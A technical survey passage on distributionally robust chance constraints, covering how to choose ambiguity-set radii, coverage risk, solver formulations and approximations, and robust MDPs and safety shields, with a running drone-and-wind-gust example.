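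With fewer trials, cross-validation tends to choose a radius that is too small. Suppose the cap on risk is one in a million, and a radius of zero gives a plan with a true risk of one in 10,000. That plan has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 held-out trials without a failure. More cautious plans will usually pass too, so a planner who keeps the best-performing radius will choose zero. Bootstrapping does not help, because resampling recorded gusts never produces one stronger than the strongest on record.

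Choosing the set's size by average reward alone can even favour optimism. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) compares decisions that optimize the average over the data with decisions that optimize a worst case or a best case around it. For smooth problems without constraints, the paper shows that some worst-case or best-case decision generally earns more on new data than the plain-average decision. Sometimes only the best-case decision earns more, and it is always more sensitive to model error than the plain-average decision. The paper also warns that limited data make it hard to find the setting that earns more.

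Another way to tune caution is to balance the expected cost under the nominal distribution P̂ against the worst-case cost over the ambiguity set. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) gives the expected cost weight 1 − λ and the worst case weight λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the decisions go from optimistic to fully robust. Under mild assumptions, some value of λ makes the predicted optimal cost correct on average.

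But a harm cap needs an upper bound, and an estimate that is correct on average is often too low. If the drone's set consists of normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 1.5, and λ is 10%, the constraint is the 90/10 average from the first section. This leaves a risk of 4.7% if the standard deviation is really 1.5.

### Starting from acceptable performance

The planner can also fix the performance they need and choose the largest radius that still allows it. This is called robust satisficing. Suppose the delivery is still worthwhile with a margin of up to 5 metres. The table shows how large each kind of error can be before a 5-metre margin no longer guarantees a 1% cap. The model is again normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

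| Kind of error | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution with a larger standard deviation | 2.15 metres |
| Total variation | just under 1% |
| KL divergence | 0.095 |
| Type 1 Wasserstein | 0.023 metres |
| Type 2 Wasserstein | 0.24 metres |
| Type infinity Wasserstein | 2.67 metres |

A meteorologist can judge a standard deviation of 2.15 metres, but a type 1 distance of 2.3 centimetres is much harder to interpret. If every gust were 10 centimetres stronger, the distribution would be outside the ball of that radius, even though a 5-metre margin is easily safe against that change.

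Another version drops the fixed radius and lets the permitted harm grow with the model's error. The planner looks for the smallest number k for which every distribution P satisfies

P(harm | x) ≤ ε + k × W(P, P̂)

With a 5-metre margin, a 1% cap and the type 1 distance, k is about 0.28 per metre. If the true distribution is 0.1 metres from the model, the risk is at most about 3.8%. A ball with a radius of 0.023 metres would give no bound at that distance.

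Both versions measure how much error a plan can withstand, which is useful for comparing plans that perform equally well. They do not measure how wrong the model is. If a customer demands a margin of 2.4 metres, the largest radius will be tiny, but the optimizer will still return a plan.

### The chance that coverage fails

A radius calculated from data involves two probabilities. The chance of harm on a flight is at most ε if the set contains the true distribution, and the chance that the set misses it is at most β. In *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, Mark and Liu (2020) study a controller that replans as it receives new measurements. They assume that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β, and prove that the controller then meets its chance constraints with at least that probability.

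If the set misses the true distribution, the theorem gives no limit on harm. Counting both the chance of drawing a misleading dataset and the chance of harm on the next flight gives

P(harm) ≤ (1 − β)ε + β ≤ ε + β

With β at 5% and ε at one in a million, the bound is 5.0001%. Cutting ε to one in a billion would barely lower the bound but would make the margin much larger. The real risk may be far below 5%, because a true distribution just outside the set is often only slightly worse than those inside it, but the guarantee does not show this.

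The 5% risk also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to each flight separately. If a whole fleet uses one dataset, either every drone has coverage or none does, so flying more often does not average out the error.

In the coverage formula, β appears inside a logarithm, so a much smaller β requires only a modestly larger radius. Reducing β from 5% to one in two million multiplies the radius by at most 2.2 for one random quantity and 1.2 for ten. A planner who wants a total risk of one in a million could therefore split it equally between ε and β, setting each to one in two million.

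β covers only the risk of an unlucky sample, and it is calculated assuming that the observations are independent, the tails are as light as stated and future flights follow the same distribution. If the planner thinks there is a 1% chance that one of these assumptions is false, the total bound cannot go below 1%, however small the other two numbers are.

### Errors that old data cannot measure

More data reduce sampling error but not structural error, such as a simulator that leaves out other aircraft, and they do not reveal how much the process will change. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so for changes over time

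distance from the data to the future ≤ distance from the data to the past process + distance from the past process to the future

The planner can therefore use a radius of θ + s, where θ covers sampling error and s covers change in the distribution. As the sample size N grows, θ falls to zero but s stays fixed. Gao mentions earlier work on shifting distributions that similarly keeps the radius fixed as the sample grows.

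Dependence between samples can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. If 1,000 recorded gusts come from ten storms and gusts within a storm are nearly identical, the planner has closer to ten independent observations. For one random quantity, the sampling radius should then be about ten times larger than it would be for 1,000 independent gusts.

Past changes are some guide to s. Suppose the planner has eleven years of wind records and calculates the distance between each year and the next, which gives ten changes. If the coming change is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, the chance that it exceeds the ten observed ones is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take about a million years of records, and the ranking assumption would have to hold for all of them.

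### Experts, stress tests and monitoring

Experts can provide bounds that the records do not, preferably in physical terms. A meteorologist may not know what KL radius to choose but still be able to say that winter gusts could have a standard deviation of up to 1.5 metres. The planner can convert that into a KL radius of 0.22, a type 1 radius of 0.4 metres or a type 2 radius of 0.5 metres. Using the range of standard deviations directly may be better still, because a ball also includes many distributions that the expert did not have in mind. Experts can be overconfident, so the planner should check how often their earlier ranges contained the actual result.

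To stress-test the set, the planner writes down a specific bad case and checks whether the set contains it. Adding a 20-metre squall to 0.5% of flights gives a distribution at a type 1 distance of 0.1 metres from the model, so a radius of 0.05 metres is too small for anyone who considers such squalls possible. Passing this test shows only that the set covers this squall, and the set may still miss a hazard that nobody thought to test.

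Online monitoring can reduce the radius because the set only has to cover changes that could happen before the system reacts. Suppose the standard deviation of the gusts rises by at most 0.01 metres a day from 1 metre. If the planner can detect the change and update the plan within a week, the set has to include standard deviations up to 1.07 metres, which requires a margin of 2.49 metres at a 1% cap. If the plan has to last 90 days, the set has to include standard deviations up to 1.9 metres, which requires a margin of 4.42 metres.

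This depends on change being gradual. If the risk suddenly jumps from one in a million to one in a thousand, a monitor that counts collisions will take about 1,000 flights to record the first one. Counting near misses gives earlier warning if the same change also makes them more common.

Each update also adds a chance that the set misses the true distribution. If the planner builds a new 95% set from fresh, independent data each month, there is a 71% chance that at least one of 24 sets misses it. Limiting that chance to 5% requires a β of about 0.2% for each set.

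A new dataset changes both the centre and the radius of the ball. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) shows that, under smoothness conditions and strong enough discounting of future costs, a system's robust long-run cost changes by at most a constant times the change in radius plus the distance between the old and new centres. A small update therefore cannot cause a large jump in the predicted cost. However, the bound applies to average discounted cost, and the probability of a rare harm can change much more abruptly.

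### Does a judged radius hide the modelling problem?

Turning much of this evidence into a number takes judgment, so one objection is that the radius may only restate the original problem as a number that looks more objective than it is. The planner distrusts the model because they do not know how the world differs from it, but to choose a radius they must say how large that difference can be.

The planner's task is easier than before because they need only an upper limit on the error. They do not need to know whether the standard deviation is 1.2 or 1.4 if the set covers everything up to 1.5. If the centre and type of set stay the same, a larger radius never weakens the guarantee. Other people can also recalculate the plan with a radius they find more credible.

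A radius is hard to interpret on its own. Among normal distributions with mean 0, for example, a KL radius of 0.01 allows a standard deviation up to about 10% larger than the model's, not 1%. A given radius also defines a different set if the planner changes the ground metric or the nominal distribution. And because a smaller radius gives better performance, anyone under pressure to get a plan approved has a reason to judge the model accurate.

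A more defensible procedure is to list the distributions that the set must contain, give the evidence for each, and choose the set before seeing which plans it rules out. A meteorologist or an accident investigator can then dispute the modelling assumptions in the list. This may be adequate for a 1% cap. For a cap of one in a million, the people who wrote the list would have to be almost certain that it omits nothing important, and nobody has recorded enough such judgments to show an error rate that low.

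## How hard is the constraint to compute?

Checking whether one plan meets the constraint is usually much easier than finding the best plan that does. For a moment set and a single linear constraint, both tasks are easy because the robust constraint is a second-order cone constraint. For a divergence ball, the robust constraint reduces to an ordinary chance constraint with a lower cap on the probability of violation, which is as hard to handle as any other chance constraint. A Wasserstein ball around recorded samples needs its own methods.

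### Checking one plan

For N samples and a type 1 ball of radius θ, the transport-cost test adds the εN smallest distances to harm and compares the total with θN. Once the distances are known, sorting and adding them takes about a second for a million samples. For a linear constraint, a short formula gives each distance.

For the nonlinear constraints that Hota and colleagues cover, computing each distance means solving a separate optimization problem to find the smallest change to the sample that would cause harm. If a neural network predicts the drone's path, the planner has to find the nearest pattern of gusts for which the network predicts a collision. A search may find one such pattern without showing that there is none closer. For networks built from the common ReLU units, even deciding whether a harmful input exists within a given distance is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm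 solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

A search that misses the nearest harmful input makes a plan look safer than it is. Suppose there are ten samples, the cap is 20% and θ is 0.05 metres, so the two smallest distances must total at least 0.5 metres. If those distances are really 0.1 and 0.3 metres, the plan should fail, but it passes if the search finds harmful inputs only at 0.3 and 0.4 metres. A safe check therefore needs a lower bound on each distance, and a search gives only an upper bound.

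### Searching for the best plan

When the plan is a single margin, a wider margin is always safer, so the planner can find the smallest safe margin by bisection. Most plans have many variables, and changing one may move some samples closer to harm and others further away, so which samples count in the test depends on the plan.

Chen and colleagues express this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the plan x costs cᵀx, and harm occurs when the weighted total ξᵀx reaches b. For samples ξ̂₁ to ξ̂_N, the program is

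minimize cᵀx subject to

εN·t − (s₁ + … + s_N) ≥ θN·‖x‖\*

b − ξ̂ᵢᵀx + M·qᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ for every i

M·(1 − qᵢ) ≥ t − sᵢ for every i

sᵢ ≥ 0 and qᵢ is 0 or 1 for every i

The variable t is a threshold distance, and sᵢ is the amount by which sample i falls short of it. Both are multiplied by ‖x‖\* to avoid dividing by it. The earlier plan had ten samples, the nearest 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres from harm, and a 20% cap. If ‖x‖\* is 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives the first sample a shortfall of 0.3 and the others none. The left-hand side of the first constraint is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, the sum of the two smallest distances. No other threshold gives a larger value, so the plan satisfies the constraint only if it passes the transport-cost test.

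The variable qᵢ is 1 if sample i is counted as harmful and 0 if it isn't, and M is a constant large enough to switch constraints off. If qᵢ is 0, the second constraint uses the sample's actual gap from the limit. If qᵢ is 1, that constraint is switched off and the third makes the shortfall at least t, so the sample's distance counts as zero. Without qᵢ, a gust that pushed the drone 3 metres into the wall would count as a distance of −3 instead of 0.

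These yes-or-no choices make the search hard, and the ordinary, non-robust sampled problem has them too. Solving it means choosing which samples may be harmful, and with 100 samples and a 10% cap there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Both problems are NP-hard even with linear constraints.

Robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables (the threshold and the N shortfalls) and N constraints, where N is the number of samples. With 100 samples and a plan of 50 variables, the ordinary and robust problems both have 100 yes-or-no variables. The ordinary problem has 50 continuous variables and 101 constraints, while the robust problem has 151 continuous variables and 201 constraints.

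### Two safe approximations

The worst-case CVaR approximation removes the yes-or-no variables by letting harmful samples have negative distances. Standard software can solve the resulting convex problem with many more samples, but the stricter constraint can reject good plans.

Suppose a 1-metre gust hits the drone on 8% of recorded flights and the air is still on the rest. The probability of harm is capped at 10%, and airspace rules limit the margin to 0.5 metres. At that margin, the nearest 10% of samples are the 8% that are already harmful and 2% that are 0.5 metres from harm. The transport cost is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the plan passes for any radius up to 1 centimetre. Under the approximation, each harmful sample counts as −0.5, so the total is 0.08 × (−0.5) + 0.01 = −0.03 and the plan fails. The approximation rejects every margin below 0.8 metres, so it finds no plan within the 0.5-metre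 limit.

Chen and colleagues show how far other convex approximations could improve on the CVaR approximation. They multiply each sample's signed distance by a slope between 0 and 1. Some choice of slopes recovers the exact optimum, but finding it is NP-hard. If all the slopes must be equal, the best choice is 1, which gives the CVaR approximation.

The approximation is exact if no sample is harmful under the optimal plan. This always holds when ε ≤ 1/N, because one harmful sample would then use up the whole cap. In that case, the constraint only requires every sample to be at least θ/ε from harm. A linear constraint with a cap of one in a million is therefore easy to compute with up to a million samples, though the margin it requires may be impractically large.

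The Bonferroni approximation is for joint constraints, which cap the probability that any of several failures happens. It splits the cap into a separate constraint for each failure, so a 10% cap might become 5% for hitting each of two walls. This is safe because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the plan affects only the limits and does not multiply the random quantities, each separate constraint becomes a linear inequality.

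Splitting the cap can rule out plans that meet it when failures happen together. Suppose two drones fly past separate walls, each with a margin of 0.9 metres, and the same 1-metre gust hits both on 8% of flights. The probability that at least one crashes is 8%, which is within the 10% cap. But each drone needs a share of more than 8%, so the two shares would total more than 16%. The CVaR approximation accepts this plan for any radius up to 1 centimetre.

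In other cases, Bonferroni works where CVaR fails. For example, if the first drone is limited to a margin of 0.5 metres and the second flies where there has never been wind, the planner can give the first drone almost the whole cap. For moment sets, however, a well-scaled CVaR approximation is always at least as good as Bonferroni.

### Several constraints at once

Joint constraints need an exact method because both approximations can fail. If the plan affects only the limits, the distance to harm is the distance to the nearest limit. In that case, Chen and colleagues' program still needs only one yes-or-no variable per sample.

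The problem is harder when the plan multiplies the random quantities, as the size of an investment multiplies its return. Each constraint can then have its own ‖x‖\*, so multiplying t and sᵢ by a single norm no longer works. *Strong Formulations for Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Left-Hand Side Uncertainty* (Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating the random quantities in each constraint as a separate, larger vector. This enlarges the ambiguity set, so the result is safe but more conservative than the original constraint.

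Joint constraints are also difficult for moment sets. The CVaR approximation combines them by weighting each one and taking the largest weighted violation. The weights change the CVaR but not whether any constraint fails. With the best weights, the approximation is exact for a known mean and covariance, but finding those weights is a non-convex problem. Hanasusanto and colleagues found an exact convex form for some sets with a known mean and a bound on dispersion. This requires that the plan affect only the constraints' limits, and the result fails under even slightly weaker conditions.

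### Solving times

Chen and colleagues timed their exact program on a delivery problem with five factories and up to 50 distribution centres. The joint constraint required a probability of at least 90% that all centres receive enough goods. The table shows median times over 100 random problems with 50 centres. Where the solver did not finish within an hour, the table shows the optimality gap, which is the difference between the cost of the best plan found and a proven lower bound on the cost of any plan.

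| Samples | Ordinary chance constraint | Robust, radius 0.001 | Robust, larger radii that allow a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 seconds | 167 seconds | 0.2–0.3 seconds |
| 100 | 1,293 seconds | 0.8% gap | 5–20 seconds |
| 150 | 0.4% gap | 3.0% gap | 189–325 seconds |

The robust problem was harder to solve than the ordinary one at the smallest radius but much easier at larger radii. At a larger radius, the constraint permits fewer combinations of harmful samples, and the set of acceptable plans is closer to convex. The number of samples affected the difficulty far more than the number of centres did.

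They also compared the exact program with an approximation by Weijun Xie and Shabbir Ahmed that solves an easier problem and scales up the answer until it meets the constraint. The task was to use 100 samples to choose the cheapest portfolio of 50 assets that would reach a target return. Across six combinations of cap and radius, the approximation's median cost was 1.1 to 2.9 times the exact optimum, and the approximation took 5 to 11 times as long as the exact program. But the approximation has no guarantee on cost in this setting, and it was faster with larger samples.

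The large constant M is one reason the exact program slows down. A solver finds lower bounds on cost by letting each qᵢ be a fraction. If M is very large, a tiny fraction is enough to switch a constraint off, and the bound is too weak to rule out many combinations.

Ho-Nguyen and colleagues strengthen the program by adding the ordinary sampled constraint, which every robust plan already meets because the Wasserstein ball contains the empirical distribution. They prove that the same qᵢ can be used in both constraints, which lets them require that at most εN of these variables equal 1. This limits how badly any sample can violate its constraint, so a much smaller constant can replace M.

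Tests of both versions used 100 problems of each size, ten radii and a one-hour limit. The resource problem has a joint constraint, with 10 resources and 20 types of customer.

| Problem | Samples | Solved by the basic program | Solved by the stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Portfolio | 300 | 82 | 87 |
| Portfolio | 500 | 36 | 64 |
| Portfolio | 1,000 | 1 | 51 |
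| Resource planning | 100 | 25 | 74 |
| Resource planning | 300 | 0 | 24 |

On the resource problems with 300 samples, the basic program stopped with average gaps above 90%, while the stronger program's gaps were at most about 14%. But with 500 samples and a radius of 0.02, the stronger program solved none of the ten portfolio problems, while the basic program solved four. At a radius of 0.001, neither program solved any portfolio problem with 300 samples or more.

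If the solver stops early with an optimality gap, a better plan may exist, but the safety guarantee still holds as long as the plan it found passes the transport-cost test.

### Avoiding the yes-or-no choices

The yes-or-no variables arise because the ball is centred on separate samples. Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that a smooth centre can remove them. Suppose the nominal distribution is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the ground metric measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis norm). For a cap of at most 50%, a single linear constraint is then equivalent to

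μᵀx + k·√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b

This constraint has the same form as the one for a moment set. The multiplier k depends on the cap and radius but not on the plan, so the planner can calculate it once in advance. At a 1% cap, k is 3.66 for a radius of 0.01 and 12.7 for a radius of 0.1, which matches the drone's margins for a type 1 ball.

For joint constraints, the set of acceptable plans is provably convex if the plan affects only the limits and the nominal distribution is log-concave. Normal and exponential distributions are log-concave, as are uniform distributions on convex regions. This case has no simple formula, so one algorithm fixes a budget and finds the largest radius it allows, then adjusts the budget until that radius matches the required one. The algorithm converges to the best plan, but each step requires solving a problem involving ordinary joint probabilities.

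A normal centre makes the constraint easier to compute, but if the true distribution has heavier tails than the normal, the radius has to cover that difference as well as sampling error.

*ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* keeps the samples but avoids a full search over combinations. ALSO-X sets a limit on the objective and finds the plan within it that has the smallest average violation, which is a convex problem when the constraints are convex. It tightens the limit if that plan meets the cap and loosens it otherwise. For convex constraints, its plan is never worse than the CVaR approximation's. ALSO-X+ improves the result by alternating between choosing which samples to protect and choosing the plan. Both methods also work for a type infinity ball. In the example where a gust hits 8% of flights, ALSO-X would accept any margin wider than the radius. Because ALSO-X accepts only plans that meet the cap,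 a poor search can only worsen the objective value.

### Certifying a simulator by sampling

Many simulators are too complicated for any of these programs, but the planner can still certify a plan by running it in the simulator. Cherenson and colleagues' method does this for a type infinity ball of radius θ. Each run gets a safety score, which is negative if the run ends in harm. The method counts a run as a failure if its score is at most Lθ, where L limits how fast the score can change with the random inputs. If n independent runs produce no failures, then, as with real trials, the worst-case probability of harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

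At one second per run, the three million runs needed for a cap of one in a million would take a single processor 35 days. These runs must also be separate from any used to choose the plan, unless the planner corrects for the number of plans considered.

For a type 1 ball, a run with a positive score v is at least v/L from harm. The transport-cost test needs this lower bound, so the planner can use v/L in place of the true distance. The radius must then also cover the difference between the simulated runs and the full nominal distribution.

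The number of runs counted as failures depends on L. If the drone's controller amplifies gusts so that L is 4, a radius of 0.1 metres means counting every run that comes within 0.4 metres of the wall. A planner who believes L is 2 will count only those within 0.2 metres. Estimating L by comparing pairs of runs is unsafe, because the steepest change observed can be smaller than the steepest change possible. Multiplying together bounds for each layer of a neural network gives a safe value, but it is often far too large. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give an L of 1,024, so the planner would have to count every run within 102 metres of the wall. If a small change in a gust can make the score jump, no finite L exists.

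### What a verifier must check

A verifier can recompute the distances from the finished plan and check the inequality directly, without relying on the solver or repeating its search. This catches violations that the solver's tolerance can hide. Solvers usually accept a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number, and if M is a million, an error that small in qᵢ can loosen a constraint by 10 units.

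The program itself can also accept a bad plan in a special case. Ho-Nguyen and colleagues point out that buying nothing in the portfolio problem satisfies all the basic constraints if every qᵢ is 1, although it never reaches the target return. The distance formula divides by ‖x‖\*, which is zero for this plan. Requiring that at most εN samples count as harmful removes the error.

The verifier must also check that the samples and nominal distribution are the intended ones, and that there is evidence for the radius, the ground metric and L. If M is too small, the program rejects some acceptable plans, but if L or θ is too small, it can accept unsafe ones.

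The CVaR and Bonferroni approximations overstate the risk, so an optimizer cannot use their errors to exceed the cap. A search for the worst distribution understates the risk whenever it misses the worst case, and the optimizer will favour plans whose risk is understated, even if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution.

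## What changes when the world model predicts a sequence of steps?

So far the drone has made one decision and faced one gust. A system that acts repeatedly needs a model of how each action changes its situation, and errors in that model can add up over successive steps. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

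A robust MDP puts an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) around each transition distribution. The set can take any of the forms in earlier sections, including the Wasserstein balls that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) lists among the uses of transport distances. The policy must meet the risk cap for every choice of transition distributions from these sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces robust MDPs back to 1973 and presents them as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the transition distributions.

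### How small errors add up

Suppose every transition distribution in the model is within total variation distance δ of the true one. Under any fixed policy, the probability of an event in the first T steps, such as a collision, can then differ between the model and the world by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^T

Dalrymple and colleagues' correction for model error has the same form. We can see why it holds by running the model and the world side by side from the same state. Their next-state distributions share at least 1 − δ of their probability, so we can pair the runs so that both move to the same state with at least that probability. They stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, and only runs that separate can differ in whether a collision happens.

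With δ = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 9.5%. A drone that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. Over that time, δ would have to be about one in 100,000 to keep the bound below 1%, and about one in a billion to keep it below one in a million.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one system never fails and the other fails with probability δ at every step. For many models, the error is much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate replaced the continuous humidity scale in a weather model with 1,000 levels, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.003 in the chance of two consecutive rainy days out of three. The actual error was about 0.0004.

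Discounting can hide how errors accumulate over many steps. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) applies the same bound to a distance that gives longer trajectories less weight. If each extra step halves the weight, an error of 0.0001 per step gives a total distance of at most about 0.0002. The probability of a collision within 1,000 steps could still be wrong by 9.5 percentage points.

### The robust recursion

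A planner can often get a much tighter bound by working backwards from the end of the plan. Let hₖ(s) be the lowest worst-case probability of reaching harm within k steps that any policy can guarantee from state s. It is 1 if s is already harmful, and h₀(s) is 0 if s is safe. For every other case,

hₖ(s) = min over a of [ sup over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) hₖ₋₁(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The adversary picks the distribution that leads to the most dangerous states, and the planner picks the action that minimizes the resulting damage.

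Suppose the drone is either clear of the wall or close to it. The table gives the probability of each dangerous transition. If that transition does not happen, the drone is clear at the next step.

| State and action | Dangerous transition | Model's estimate | Ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, fly on | To close | 10% | 5–15% |
| Close, brake | To a crash | 2% | 1–3% |
| Close, climb | To a crash | 1% | 0–6% |

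With one step left, a clear drone cannot crash, and a close one should brake because braking lowers its worst-case risk from 6% to 3%. With two steps left, the risk for a clear drone is 0.15 × 3% = 0.45%. With three, it is 0.15 × 3% + 0.85 × 0.45%, or about 0.83%, which meets a 1% cap. With four, it is 1.22%, so no policy can guarantee that the risk stays within the cap.

A planner that treated the estimates as exact would climb, and would calculate a three-step risk of 0.19%. If climbing actually causes a crash 6% of the time and the other estimates are right, the true risk is 1.14%. The recursion avoids this mistake because it compares the actions by their worst-case risk.

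The recursion also uses more information than the general bound. The largest error at any step is 5 percentage points, so the general bound allows a total error of 14% over three steps. The recursion gives a total risk of only 0.83% because it counts errors only where they can lead to a crash.

For plans with no time limit, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a function β that assigns each state a risk between 0 and 1. If applying the recursion once does not raise β at any state, then β is an upper bound on the risk under the best policy. A verifier can therefore check a proposed β with one pass over the states and actions.

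### Why the worst case must separate by state

The recursion chooses the worst distribution separately in each state. This gives the exact worst case only if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states, a property called rectangularity. An (s, a)-rectangular set allows a separate choice for every state and action. An s-rectangular set can link the choices for different actions in the same state, but not choices in different states.

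Grand-Clément shows that, under either condition, finding the worst case for a fixed memoryless policy amounts to solving an MDP in which the adversary's actions are the transition distributions. Without rectangularity, this can be NP-hard. One proof constructs a set for which the adversary does best by visiting every state exactly once before returning to the start, so an efficient method for finding the worst case would also solve a routing problem known to be NP-hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard in general.

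Real model errors are often linked across states. Suppose a drone passes a wall to its north on the way out and another to its south on the way back. A steady wind blows either north or south, with a 1% chance of causing a crash on the leg where it blows towards the wall. The risk for the round trip is 1% whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set allows the wind to reverse between the legs, so the worst-case risk is almost 2%, and a planner with a 1.5% cap would reject the trip even though its actual risk is 1%. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that such links arise naturally from shared parameters and from confidence regions that cover several transitions jointly.

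Enlarging a linked set until it is rectangular preserves coverage, so the result is more conservative but no less safe. The larger set also protects against some processes with memory, such as gusts that come in spells, where the next state depends on more than the current state and action. The recursion's bound still holds as long as the true distribution at each step, given everything that has happened so far, lies in the set. That set must therefore include the distribution during a gusty spell as well as the long-run average.

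Rectangular worst cases can also leave out what a policy could learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the planner does not know which one. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, while a policy with memory can choose at random once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3. The gain would disappear if the adversary could swap the actions before every choice.

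It is hard to keep both the links and the recursion. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, explains that less rectangular sets give less conservative results but make the problem harder to solve. For (s, a)-rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities, evaluating a fixed memoryless policy takes polynomial time. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds the best policy when the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies non-rectangular sets that still allow a recursion, and concludes that they do not provide "a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance".

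### A cap on harm is not a cap on expected cost

Hₖ above is a probability for the whole trajectory. Most constrained reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error subject to limits, instead gives each step a cost c and caps the expected discounted total:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If a policy has a 20% chance of crashing at step 300 of a flight and no other risk, its expected discounted cost is 0.2 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.0098. The policy therefore satisfies a cost limit of 0.01 despite its 20% chance of crashing.

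Without discounting, a limit on the expected cost would also limit the probability of a crash in this example, because the two would be equal. This doesn't hold when the cost measures an amount, such as time in restricted airspace. A limit of 10 minutes on the average time permits a policy that spends 20 minutes there on half its flights and none on the rest. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 1% of flights spend 10 minutes or more there, the planner would have to limit the average to 6 seconds.

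*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) caps the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a budget d. This is a true chance constraint, but the total is discounted too. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and d of 0.01, a crash with a cost of 1 exceeds the budget only if it happens within about the first 458 steps.

### Interval models and robust shields

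Probabilistic model checkers are programs that calculate the probability that a system meets a formal requirement, such as reaching its destination without a collision. Some accept interval MDPs, which give each transition lower and upper bounds on its probability, as in the drone example. The worst case is easy to find by giving every next state its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds.

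*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses such models to represent continuous systems by finitely many states, and notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm already implement the robust recursion. According to *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), checking an interval MDP against requirements written in a standard probabilistic logic takes polynomial time.

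A shield uses the same calculation to restrict an agent's actions while it learns. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a violation budget, the probability of harm it may still incur. At each step, the shield lets the agent randomize over actions and future budgets if the worst-case expected future budget is no more than the current budget. Each future budget must also be at least β for its state, so that the agent always has a safe way to continue.

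In the drone example, three steps from the end with a 1% budget, the agent could reserve the minimum of 0.45% in case the drone is clear at the next step. That leaves about 4.1% in case it is close, because 0.15 × 4.1% + 0.85 × 0.45% is about 1%. If it does get close, braking uses 3% and climbing uses 6%, so the shield can allow climbing with probability up to about 37%. A simpler shield that banned every action with a worst case above 4.1% would never allow climbing.

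The paper proves that every policy the shield allows meets the cap for every model in the set. Under further conditions, the shield also allows a policy that performs almost as well as any given safe policy, and exactly as well if β is exact. The safety proof does not depend on where the set came from.

When the set comes from data, it must contain the true distribution for all states and actions at once, because the agent may reach a state where the set is wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of error among all possible transitions. With 100 states, four actions and 95% overall confidence, 20,000 safe trials of one action still do not rule out a crash probability of about 0.07%. If the agent faced that probability at each of 1,000 steps, its total risk of crashing would be about 51%.

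Their remedy is to assume either that the planner knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The second assumption is dangerous when harms are rare. If the assumed minimum is 0.1%, enough data can lead the method to rule out a crash that happens once in 10,000 steps. In their experiments, shields that used point estimates often missed the safety target when samples were scarce, while the robust shields either met it or could not be built.

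### Why pricing the constraint can fail

Another common approach replaces the constraint with a penalty. The algorithm multiplies the constrained quantity by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, finds the best policy and adjusts the weight. This gives the correct optimal value if strong duality holds, meaning that the best value under the ideal weight equals the best value under the constraint.

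For a single transition model, strong duality holds under mild conditions. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) proves a version for chance constraints, assuming a known, continuous model with a closed safe set and at least one feasible policy. In a robust problem, however, the reward and the constraint can have different worst-case models, and both models can change with the policy. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) explains that the set of achievable worst-case visit frequencies may then not be convex, in which case the usual proof of strong duality fails.

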